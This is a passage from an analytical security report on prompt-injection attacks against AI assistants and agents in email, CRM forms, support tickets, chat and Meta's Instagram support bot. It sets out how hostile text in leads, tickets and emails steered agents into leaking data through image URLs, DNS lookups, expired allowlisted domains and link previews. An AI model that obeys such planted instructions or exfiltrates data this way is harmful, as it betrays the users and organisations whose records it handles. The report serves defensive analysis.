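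Here "likelihood" means how easy an attack is. None of the six scores measures how often anyone tries it or how often it works. For nearly all the scenarios the scores are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Lowering any one score by a point would reduce the four critical risks to very high, but the same ten risks would still be rated high or above. The headline rating is therefore reasonably robust, but it isn't a forecast.

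The ratings with defences in place are less certain. Nassi and colleagues estimate, but did not test, that a combination of defences would bring every risk down to medium or lower, because an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The new average is 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If an attacker needed only an ordinary laptop instead of the cluster, the average would be 1.5, and six of the risks would return to high. A laptop could plausibly be enough, since the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier with ordinary prose. Some of the proposed defences, such as asking the user to confirm an action, may hold up better because they don't depend on recognising hostile wording.

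Google received the report on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper that June, it said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier for malicious instructions. It had also rerun the original attacks with many variations. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, which is hard to reconcile with recorded attacks on a live product.

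### Manus: a warning after the action

Manus is an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail and other services. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports tests by Salt Labs, a security research group. In the first test, Manus recognised a hidden instruction in an email as malicious and told the user, but Salt Labs noticed that the agent had started to follow the instruction and stopped only when a security mechanism intervened.

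The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual encoding and emailed it. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the code on the agent's server. It warned the user afterwards. The code did nothing except prove that it could run, so Salt Labs showed that a stranger could run code on the server by sending an email, but did not demonstrate data theft. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug-bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable.

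A log of this incident would show that the detector worked, because it produced an alert. An organisation needs to know whether the alert came before the agent acted, as well as what share of attacks the detector flags.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Within the attacker's reach | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | User asks Copilot about a topic in the email | Material in Copilot's context | Image request through a Teams service | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
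| SearchLeak | User clicks a crafted link | Email, calendar and files the user can access | Image request through Bing | On Microsoft's servers, 2026 |
| Gemini summary | User asks for a summary | The text of the summary | The user, who phones the attacker | Not established |
| Calendar invitation | User asks Gemini about events, and often replies once | Email subjects, meeting titles, home devices, phone apps | Browser or Zoom, or no exit needed | Confirmations, link checks and a classifier, by June 2025 |
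| Manus | Agent reads the email | Code on the agent's server | None demonstrated | Fixed before publication |

In the two Gemini cases and in EchoLeak, an ordinary request to the assistant triggered the attack. Staff training offers little protection against such attacks, because staff are meant to ask the assistant for summaries. In SearchLeak, the victim received a link, which could have raised suspicion.

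Ravia, Taler, and Nassi and colleagues all describe successful attacks without saying how often the attacks failed. The security firm Adversa also gave no success rate when it published an attack on the chatbot Grok in August 2026. When asked, it said it had tried 20 times since June and succeeded in 40% of attempts, according to excerpts carried with The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot Personal Flaws Could Let One Click Exfiltrate Data* (2026). That rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but someone who saw only one successful demonstration would not know that most attempts failed.

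### Whether the repairs closed a class of attack

A repair can block one path, such as a particular way of writing a link, or a whole class of paths, such as every outgoing request that the user hasn't approved. The history of image requests suggests that repairs have often blocked only one path.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in Superhuman, an email application. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile email made the assistant send the content of dozens of other messages, some of them financial or medical, to a Google Form that the attacker controlled. The attack worked because the application trusted images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, much the same mistake that Aim Labs had publicised seven months earlier. Superhuman issued a fix.

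SearchLeak is more telling because it involved Microsoft again. Ravia's 2025 report listed the image domains that Copilot trusted, including Bing. A year later, Varonis used Bing to fetch an outside address, as EchoLeak had done with Teams. Whatever Microsoft changed in May 2025, it left at least one trusted service that could be used this way.

Even a perfect list of trusted domains would cover only requests from the user's browser. In *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, The Record reports that the security firm Radware found a way to steal information through a ChatGPT research tool by sending an email. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the data went out from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's organisation could not see it.

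Varonis also found that crafted links worked against both the personal and enterprise versions of Copilot. It reported the first case, in Copilot Personal, in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. A Varonis research director told eSecurityPlanet, in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that SearchLeak then extended the method to the enterprise version. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed three more one-click flaws in Copilot Personal. EchoLeak entered by email, while the later Copilot flaws all needed a click, so they don't show that the email route reopened. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it includes EchoLeak in this pattern and says that each attack bypassed the protections from the previous fix.

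Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes after EchoLeak. One strips certain links and images from external content, which mainly blocks known attack paths. The other lets Copilot exclude external communications in some settings. Where an organisation uses this option, it would stop the whole class of email attacks, but Copilot could no longer use messages from customers and suppliers to answer questions.

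If Manus's detector now recognises one more encoding, an attacker can look for another. The repair is much broader if the agent no longer runs any code that it finds in an email. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier problem of this kind, reported to Manus in June 2025, in which an injection exposed the password to the agent's own development server.

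Google's confirmations come closest to blocking a whole class of attacks, because they apply to an action regardless of the wording that led to it. But they can't prevent the false warning in the Gemini summary, because the assistant takes no action there that a user could refuse.

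## Researchers' case reports: web forms, support tickets and workplace chat

An email keeps some evidence of its origin, such as the sender's address and the warning that many mail systems add to outside messages. Text from a web form or support portal often loses that evidence when software copies the text into a database record. Employees and AI systems later read the record as one of the organisation's own.

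### How a stranger's text becomes a company record

A visitor to a manufacturer's website might ask for a quote through a form with boxes for a name, company, email address and description of the request. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead tool saves the answers in the manufacturer's customer relationship management (CRM) system as a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. A salesperson may later add phone call notes and the likely size of the deal.

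The salesperson knows that the visitor wrote the description. An AI agent that looks up the lead may receive only a list of fields and their contents, without being told whether a stranger or a colleague wrote each one. A safeguard for email from outside the organisation won't help, because the text reaches the model as the result of a database query.

The record has lost its provenance, the history of who wrote the text and how it got there. Without that history, a system can't apply the rule David C passed on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

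### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry that waited for a question

In September 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent-building platform, Agentforce. Any company using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on could have been affected. Martin (2025) quotes Noma's account at length in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*.

The researchers first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. It answered them, which Noma took as a sign that the agent's role was not tightly limited. This is fairly weak evidence, since an agent that answers trivia might still refuse to leak records, but it gave the researchers a reason to continue.

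They then looked for a form field that could hold a long message and chose the description field. It accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. That is roughly 7,000 words, far more than a genuine enquiry needs and enough for instructions with several steps.

The submitted text sat in the CRM without effect until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the lead. Noma also wrote the employee's question, which was meant to sound like a normal business request and make the agent process the description. The demonstration shows that a plausible question could trigger the attack, but not how many of the questions salespeople really ask would do so. Noma lists predictable employee queries among the contributing faults, and an attacker could easily guess that someone will ask about a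 new lead.

Agentforce followed the visitor's instructions along with the employee's request. In the test described in SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the hostile text mixed harmless instructions with one to collect email addresses from the CRM. The agent could look up those addresses, although the visitor had no right to see them, and it sent them out by including them in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

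Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image, but one domain on its list of allowed domains had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Noma says theft would have been impossible without a way past this policy.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 but no CVE; The Register (2025) says it did not require one. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw or stolen data. This leaves customers with less information than Microsoft gave about EchoLeak, which it said had affected nobody, though the refusal isn't evidence of abuse. Customers can check for themselves because a hostile lead stays in the CRM until someone deletes it, and Noma advises companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

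### Salesforce's repair and the attack that got past it

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, so data could no longer leak through it. From 8 September it also enforced a list of trusted web addresses for all Agentforce and Einstein (its older brand of AI features) agents, which stopped their output from sending data to any address outside the list.

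The second change was much broader than the first because it applied to any unlisted address, however the attack was worded. A hostile lead could still steer the agent. Salesforce's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

In the same summer, Salesforce made its agents ask for confirmation before more of their standard actions. According to its *Security Advisories*, it added confirmation to updates of customer contact details on 14 August 2025, and to actions such as cancelling an order, creating a case and resetting a password on 25 August. The advisories mention prompt injection but not ForcedLeak. These confirmations would not have prevented that attack, because the agent only read records and displayed an image. Confirmation also works only if the person confirming is not the attacker, and when a customer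 chats directly with a service agent, the customer may be the one asked.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs, the research team of another agent security company, used the same kind of form to extract data. They published the attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine describes it in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. A hostile lead again caused the agent to query the CRM, but this time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a domain's address before connecting to it. The name being looked up can contain data, so an attacker who runs the domain's name server receives that data even if no page or image loads.

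Salesforce's trusted-address control should have removed the attacker's address from the agent's output before any lookup took place, but Zenity found that it missed some addresses. Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce finished the fix on 18 August. The list of trusted addresses was a sensible way to block a whole class of data leaks, but it depended on software recognising every address in the output.

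In its test, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes. The agent's query tool could also have retrieved any other data it had access to, which in a typical sales system includes accounts and contacts. Neither fix reduced this access. A company that had limited the agent to the lead it was handling would have lost far less in both attacks.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule Security published two more form attacks, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, in April 2026, when it announced its first $7 million of funding. Its description of them, in Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), appears alongside a pitch for a product that blocks such attacks. ShareLeak has solid vendor confirmation, while PipeLeak has less.

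ShareLeak affected agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files. An outsider wrote instructions in a comment field, and the agent read them when it handled the submission. Data then went to a server the attacker controlled, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The instructions imitated a system message, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

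Microsoft assigned ShareLeak the identifier CVE-2026-21520. A copy of Microsoft's advisory data in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the attacker needed no account and no action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, confirmed it, issued an official fix and listed it as not exploited. Its CVSS score is 7.5, well below ForcedLeak's 9.4, but the gap is a poor guide to how the two flaws compare in danger. The score is based on ShareLeak revealing data within one component and changing nothing, and 7.5 is the highest score the formula allows for such a flaw.

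Claw Times, an online publication, claims that Microsoft's patch did not fully stop the data theft. It dates Capsule's report to 24 November 2025 and the patch to 15 January 2026. Supporting the claim would require repeating the attack after 15 January and showing that data still got out, and Claw Times describes no such test. Its article, from the week of the disclosure, also calls the patch four months old when it was three. Help Net Security, which carries Capsule's own description, calls the flaw patched. On this evidence the claim is unsupported. A different message could quite possibly still succeed, as happened to Salesforce, but that would be a new finding about Copilot Studio and not proof that the January patch failed.

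PipeLeak used a public lead form to steer an Agentforce agent, much as ForcedLeak did. PipeLeak has no CVE. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on human confirmation by default for agent actions that involve email, according to Claw Times, which relays the reply from the news site VentureBeat. The quoted wording suggests a narrow repair. The confirmation step is more useful because it applies to any message that tries to make the agent send an email. It also suggests that PipeLeak sent data out by email, in which case a list of trusted web addresses would have done little to stop it.

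Both cases also show how other people can report a demonstration as a real incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents and hazards. The title of its entry on the two flaws, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), implies real thefts, and an AI system wrote the entry's summary. Capsule's researchers found the flaws by testing, and Microsoft's record lists no exploitation of ShareLeak. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check whether each entry had a victim.

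### Tickets that move between systems

Companies often copy support tickets from one system to another, and each copy can lose some of the record of where the ticket came from. For example, a customer emails a support address, and Zendesk turns the email into a ticket. If the problem looks like a software bug, an automatic rule may copy the ticket into Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work, where developers see it. Jira may list the ticket's author as the account that connects the two products instead of the customer.

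The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes one of several attacks that Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Manipulated Jira tickets caused Cursor, an AI coding agent, to reveal secrets such as API keys, which are passwords that programs use to identify themselves to one another. A developer who tells Cursor to work on a ticket can reasonably assume it came from a colleague.

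As the customer's message moved, it also reached agents with more access. A support agent might be able to look up orders and draft replies, while a coding agent on a developer's computer can often read source code and credentials, and run commands. A company that had carefully restricted its support agent could still have been exposed, because the same message reached another agent in a department that doesn't deal with customers.

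In June 2025, the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated a shorter route through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support portals. The demonstration used an AI assistant connected to Atlassian through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. An outsider submitted a ticket with hidden instructions. When a support engineer asked the assistant to work on the ticket, the assistant used the engineer's permissions to collect internal data and wrote the data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

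The attacker received the data in the reply that a support ticket normally gets, so the attack needed no image, link or forgotten domain. A list of trusted web addresses does not block this route. The company has to limit what the assistant can read while it handles an outsider's ticket, or have someone check the reply before the customer sees it.

A message can also pass between agents inside a single product. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for cloud software, reported such a case in Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow. Many companies use ServiceNow for internal support. By default, agents on the same team could find each other and hand over work. A user with few permissions put instructions in a record. When a more senior user asked a harmless agent to deal with the record, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which could read or change other records and send email.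 The second agent acted with the permissions of the senior user, who had started the task.

The first agent in the ServiceNow case had no dangerous tools of its own, so it might have passed any review. Gemini's calendar agent had relayed hostile text in a similar way. A company that assesses its agents one by one will miss this risk, so it needs to know which other agents each one can call on.

The attacker in AppOmni's report already had a low-level account, so the finding does not directly show that a stranger could do the same. But if a ServiceNow customer copied outside emails into the same records, strangers would have the same access as that user. ServiceNow replied that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation.

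Some attacks aim to change stored records. Another of Zenity's Black Hat demonstrations used crafted CRM entries to make Salesforce Einstein redirect customer contacts to attacker-controlled domains. The company would presumably keep writing to its customers, and the attacker would receive the messages. The attack doesn't need to send any data out when the hostile text runs, so a control on outgoing requests wouldn't detect it. Salesforce's confirmation step of 14 August 2025 for updates to contact details covers this kind of change, although the advisory doesn't mention Zenity.

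### Workplace chat

The best-known chat case, from August 2024, concerns Slack AI, the assistant in Slack's messaging product. The security firm PromptArmor reported that a person who could post in a public channel could steal information from channels they couldn't read. The attacker first posted a message containing instructions for the assistant. When a colleague later asked Slack AI about a password or API key they had saved in a private conversation, the assistant retrieved both the secret and the attacker's message. Its answer included a link with the secret in the address, and the attacker received the secret if the colleague clicked the link.

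Slack (2024) said it patched the problem on 20 August, the day the report appeared, and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It stressed that the scenario needed "very limited and specific circumstances", including an existing account in the same workspace. That requirement excludes strangers on the internet, but contractors and guests from other companies may have such accounts.

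Slack AI uses only messages the user can already read, but this limit did not help because the colleague was allowed to see both the secret and the public message. Such a limit doesn't stop one message from influencing what the assistant does with another. Slack still relies on it, alongside the safeguards mentioned earlier.

Companies now also connect other AI agents to Slack. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in an MCP connector that Anthropic had made for Slack and had since stopped supporting. An agent that read hostile text could post a message containing a link with private data in its address. Slack automatically visits links to show a preview, and doing so sent the data to the attacker. The main limit on the 2024 attack had been that someone had to click, but this attack didn't require it.

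The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS version 4, whose scores aren't directly comparable with those from version 3. Slack's link previews were working as designed. They became a way to leak data only when software that attackers could manipulate began writing the links. A company that switches on a new agent can therefore turn a feature it approved years earlier into a route for data leaks, without changing the feature.

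### Borrowed permissions

Most of these attacks reached valuable data because the agent worked with someone else's permissions. In ForcedLeak the agent was answering an employee with access to the CRM, and in Cato's demonstration it was helping a support engineer. Both are examples of the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, but the problem is harder to see here. Hardy's customer ran the compiler himself, whereas these attackers only write the text, and an innocent employee supplies the authority days or weeks later.

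The delay also complicates an investigation. A log will show that a salesperson asked about a lead and that the agent then queried the CRM, both of which are normal. To find the cause, an investigator has to read the lead and work out that the visitor's text prompted the query. If the company has copied the text between systems, the investigator also has to trace it back to the original form or email.

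Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of it and that such flaws are endemic to agents that use retrieval. He is right about the structure, though his company sells protection against such flaws. Both attacks send data out the same way, but a company would need different measures to keep the attacker's text from getting in. It could exclude outside email from an assistant's sources and still have an agent that reads thousands of sales leads, all written by outsiders.

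### Vendor defects and customers' choices

A vendor can fix a defect for all its customers at once, as Salesforce did with the expired domain. It is harder for the vendor to fix a problem in a customer's configuration, because the product may be doing what the customer asked.

Zenity attacked a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio that answered every email sent to its address and had access to customer records in Salesforce. A hostile email made the agent reply with those records. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises McKinsey, the consulting firm, for configuring such an agent to respond to any email, and warns readers not to do the same. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that Zenity attacked a replica it had built from a published example of McKinsey's agent. The test shows that this design was dangerous, but not that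 McKinsey's own agent leaked anything, since the real one may have had other limits.

Office 365 for IT Pros openly expresses suspicion of security researchers who exaggerate, but it calls the Zenity report sobering, which seems fair. An agent that serves the public has to accept messages from strangers, so many companies can't follow the advice to restrict who can trigger it. They can still decide which records it may search and whether its replies may include data about anyone other than the sender.

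Salesforce's trusted-address list also leaves some of the work to customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service. An administrator in a hurry may well add too many. PromptArmor advises against entries that cover any site where strangers can publish, and recommends blocking images from listed domains unless the agent needs them. A customer who ignores this advice could let data out again by the route Salesforce closed.

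ServiceNow's customers could have separated their agents into different teams or required a person to supervise the powerful ones. But ServiceNow chose the default settings, and many customers would not know they could change them. Capsule's announcement cites a Microsoft figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The people who build these agents may have no training in security, so the defaults probably determine how most of them behave.

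| Case | The vendor's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Trusted a domain that had expired | Let an agent that reads public leads search other CRM records |
| SalesBleed | Missed some addresses when removing unlisted ones | The same broad access to the CRM |
| ShareLeak | A flaw in Copilot Studio, confirmed by a CVE | Connected a form open to outsiders to an agent with internal data |
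| Jira Service Management | Offered a connection that did not separate outsiders' text | Let an assistant read internal data and write in tickets that customers see |
| ServiceNow | Let agents on a team call on each other by default | Kept the default and left powerful agents unsupervised |
| Slack AI | Allowed a link carrying private data into an answer | Kept secrets in chat messages |
| Slack connector | Left a flaw in software it no longer supported | Kept using unsupported software |

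When a vendor says it has fixed a flaw, it is referring only to the middle column. After Salesforce's fixes, an Agentforce customer could still have an agent that reads whatever a website visitor writes and can search every account in the CRM. Only the customer can change that setup, and doing so would have limited the damage from ForcedLeak and SalesBleed even before anyone discovered them.

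## Attacks in the field and how common they are

These case reports can't show whether criminals use the same methods. In the spring of 2026, attackers did take over real Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, and Meta later reported figures to US state authorities. For email and web pages, the evidence is mostly of attempts, and very little of it shows whether they worked.

### What Meta let its assistant do

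Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025 and released it widely the following March. Meta (2026) promised that it would resolve account problems from start to finish and typically respond in under five seconds. Users could ask it to report a scam, manage their privacy settings or reset a password, starting on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also listed changing contact information.

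Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account without such help could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. But a tool that helps people who can't log in needs a way other than a login to confirm who they are.

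Krebs describes a video of the attack that pro-Iranian hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker made their internet connection appear to come from near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. They then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

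The location seems to have mattered because Meta treated it as a sign of identity. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quotes a post from December in which Meta said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations. Location is weak evidence of identity because anyone who knows roughly where a person lives can fake it.

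Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly verify that the requester's email address matched the one on the account. When the two differed, the system should have rejected the request, but it sent a password reset link to the new address. Krebs mentions a code rather than a link, but in both accounts it went to an address that the owner had never registered.

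### Who lost their accounts

In the best-known cases, the attackers posted pro-Iranian material on the account of the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force and on the dormant account of the Obama White House. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the beauty retailer Sephora among the takeovers that coincided with the hackers' claims. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that the attackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

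Other attackers wanted the account names, because short Instagram usernames sell for thousands of dollars. The hackers on Telegram claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Nobody has independently confirmed that value, and the sellers had a reason to exaggerate it. The owners had trouble getting their accounts back. A security blog that The Decoder cites says Meta's manual review took days, and by then the thief had already resold the name.

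Meta reported an official total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). This is more likely a maximum than a minimum, although This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* and The Decoder both present it as a minimum. In its Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users there whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no second login check, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called this number an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own. If Meta counted the same way for Maine's form, the total is also an upper bound.

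The form doesn't show whether the total covers only the United States or the whole world. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants, 67 of whom were affected. At that rate, roughly 6,700 people would be affected nationwide. The reported total is three times as large, which suggests that it includes people abroad, although two small states may not be typical.

It is much less clear how much private data the attackers took. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had accessed. They could have read direct messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, warned that the attackers might also have entered connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

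### Whether a second login check protected the accounts

Early reports disagreed about whether hackers could take over accounts with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Engadget reported that security researchers claimed these accounts were also vulnerable. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for reverse-engineering apps, said hackers had taken one of her secondary accounts even though it had 2FA.

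The stronger evidence is that 2FA stopped this attack. The hackers who published the video said their method failed against every account that had 2FA, and they had little reason to understate what they could do. Meta's letter also says that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA.

That explanation also accounts for some of the conflicting reports. The flaw affected password resets, which are a separate step from logging in, so an attacker could change the password of a protected account without getting in. The owner would notice that something had happened. This fits Wong's report of an unexpected password change on her main account, but it doesn't explain the loss of her secondary account, which may have involved another method.

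Meta's total leaves out these protected users because it counts only people without 2FA. Attackers therefore probably reset the passwords of more accounts than they entered.

### When the attack began and when Meta stopped it

Meta dates the attack from 17 April to 31 May 2026, but members of Telegram channels may have known about the method earlier. Engadget reports that 404 Media found discussion of it from March, and the blog that The Decoder cites dates the first mention to late March, soon after the release. These dates are compatible if people discussed the flaw for weeks before anyone used it widely, or if Meta's records miss the earliest cases.

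The reports conflict more over when the attacks ended. The Decoder, relying on the same blog, says Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on the evening of Friday 29 May. Meta says it discovered the exploitation on 31 May and disabled the tool that day. Meta's date is safer to use because the company gave it in filings to state authorities and had nothing to gain from making its response look slower.

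On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and Telegram users claimed that the method still worked. Pixel Envy's *The Meta A.I.-Powered Instagram Account Takeover Problem Gets Worse* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the campaign appeared to have continued. Android Authority relays a claim that Meta had only removed a button and that attackers could still reach the assistant through its programming interface.

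Those later reports don't establish that attackers were still resetting passwords. Someone who lost an account on Saturday might not have noticed until Tuesday. Meta was also requiring a new security check on every suspect account, which might have locked out rightful owners. But Wong said both of her incidents came after Meta's announcement, and Meta has published no technical record that would rule out a few late takeovers.

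Stone also overstated what Meta had done. Meta had switched the tool off and cancelled the outstanding reset links. The letter of 5 June says Meta "will fix" the address check before it relaunches the tool, so the check was still faulty four days after the announcement. The notice of 12 June says Meta has fixed the bug.

Meta's other defences apparently did not catch the campaign for six weeks. In the March announcement, Meta had also described an AI system that prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who imitated the owner's location would have removed one of those signals.

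### A missing authorisation check

Security specialists disagree about whether the Instagram account takeover through Meta's AI assistant was prompt injection. bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's, quotes Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security firm Sophos, who calls it a form of prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks it hardly qualifies and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole account recovery process.

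Willison has the better argument. The attackers lied about who they were and made the kind of request that Meta had built the assistant to handle. They hid nothing in the request and did not try to override the assistant's instructions. An attacker could have received the same link by typing a new address into an ordinary web form with the same faulty check. If Meta had corrected the check, an attacker who completely deceived the chatbot would still have received nothing.

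Sinnott's description is understandable, because an outsider did use a conversation to get a model to do something its operator would have forbidden. But the label affects the choice of remedy, and training the model to recognise hostile instructions would have helped little here. The remedy was for ordinary software to compare two email addresses, which it can do without error.

The case is still a clear example of the confused deputy problem. Meta gave the assistant the power to start password resets on users' accounts, and an outsider got it to use that power on an account they had no right to.

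Meta says in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in a separate code path. This is probably an accurate description of the software, but it is a less convincing defence of the design, because Meta chose to let people who had not logged in talk to a tool whose safety depended entirely on that other code.

The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. Many would have, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that attackers deceive human support staff as well. Before this flaw, thieves of Instagram names sometimes bribed telephone company employees to transfer a victim's number. The assistant made the theft much easier, because anyone who had watched the video could try it without knowing an insider or waiting in a queue.

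### Phishing emails padded with harmless text

Attackers also send emails that seem designed to mislead AI email filters. In a post of 5 May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described phishing emails padded with long passages that the recipient cannot see. One contained an Adidas newsletter, and another a whole romance novel. The sender presumably hopes that an AI filter will give the harmless text enough weight to class the email as safe.

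Wescott told IT Brew that he had first noticed the tactic about three months earlier and had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine circumstances in which it would.

This is useful evidence that people are trying the tactic, but weak evidence that it fails. Even if Sublime had watched 36 independent attempts and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. The sample is also likely to contain too many failures, because Sublime's researchers can study only the emails that came to their attention. They would probably never see an email that fooled the filter and that no recipient reported.

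Bertiger and Wescott treat the padding as prompt injection, which they define as extra text that confuses a model into doing something unintended. Under a narrower definition, the model must follow instructions that nobody authorised. The padding doesn't meet that definition because a romance novel gives the filter no instructions. Two companies using different definitions could therefore correctly report very different numbers of prompt injections for the same mailbox.

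The largest number in this area comes from Barracuda, another email security company. Its *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports hidden filler text in over a million retail-themed phishing scams. As the title indicates, attackers developed the method to evade older filters, which look for known phrases. Barracuda adds that the same text can confuse AI filters and alter a language model's reading of an email. The number shows that hidden text is common in phishing, but not how many senders were targeting language models.

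Hidden text is not a reliable sign of phishing. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reports that it is widely used in malicious email, but also examined how often it occurs in legitimate messages. An organisation that counted every email with hidden text as an attack would include some legitimate mail.

### One email for the employee and the assistant

On 7 October 2026 Barracuda published a sample closer to the attacks researchers had demonstrated. Infosecurity Magazine describes the sample as an email containing both a conventional attack on the recipient and a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

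The email had a password-protected attachment, which traditional scanners have difficulty inspecting, and gave the password in the body. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or the theft of login details. The hidden instruction gave the attacker a second chance if the employee ignored the email. The assistant might describe the email as legitimate or urgent in a summary of the inbox, and the employee might then go back and open it.

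The design combines the false warning in the Gemini summary with ordinary phishing. It doesn't require a flaw in how the assistant handles images or links, because the employee carries out the harmful step. The attack would work even if the assistant could only read and summarise.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it described the assistant's response only as something the instruction could cause. The sample is therefore evidence that someone sent such an email, but not that an assistant obeyed it or that an employee lost anything.

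The same research includes an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI to add an urgent task to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The purchasing manager described earlier, whose assistant can only summarise, faces the same danger. Barracuda presents the email as a real-world example, but Infosecurity Magazine does not report that anyone made a payment because of it.

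Some attackers have also tried to influence the AI tools that examine malware. According to IT Brew, the security firm Check Point found malware in June 2025 that contained an instruction telling such tools to report it as clean. As with the padded emails, the target was the organisation's defence. A filter based on a language model has to read hostile text to do its job, so an attacker can always reach it.

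### Job applicants and other interested senders

Some people who hide instructions in documents are job applicants responding to an organisation's own call for applications, rather than criminals in the usual sense. Barracuda's examples include a CV with concealed text instructing an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

Applicants have different incentives from phishers. They have a reason to try even if the method rarely works, because adding the text takes little effort and a single interview would make it worthwhile. They also give their real names and contact details, so an employer who finds the text can identify them. This might deter careful applicants, but those who expect the software to reject their CV anyway may feel they have little to lose.

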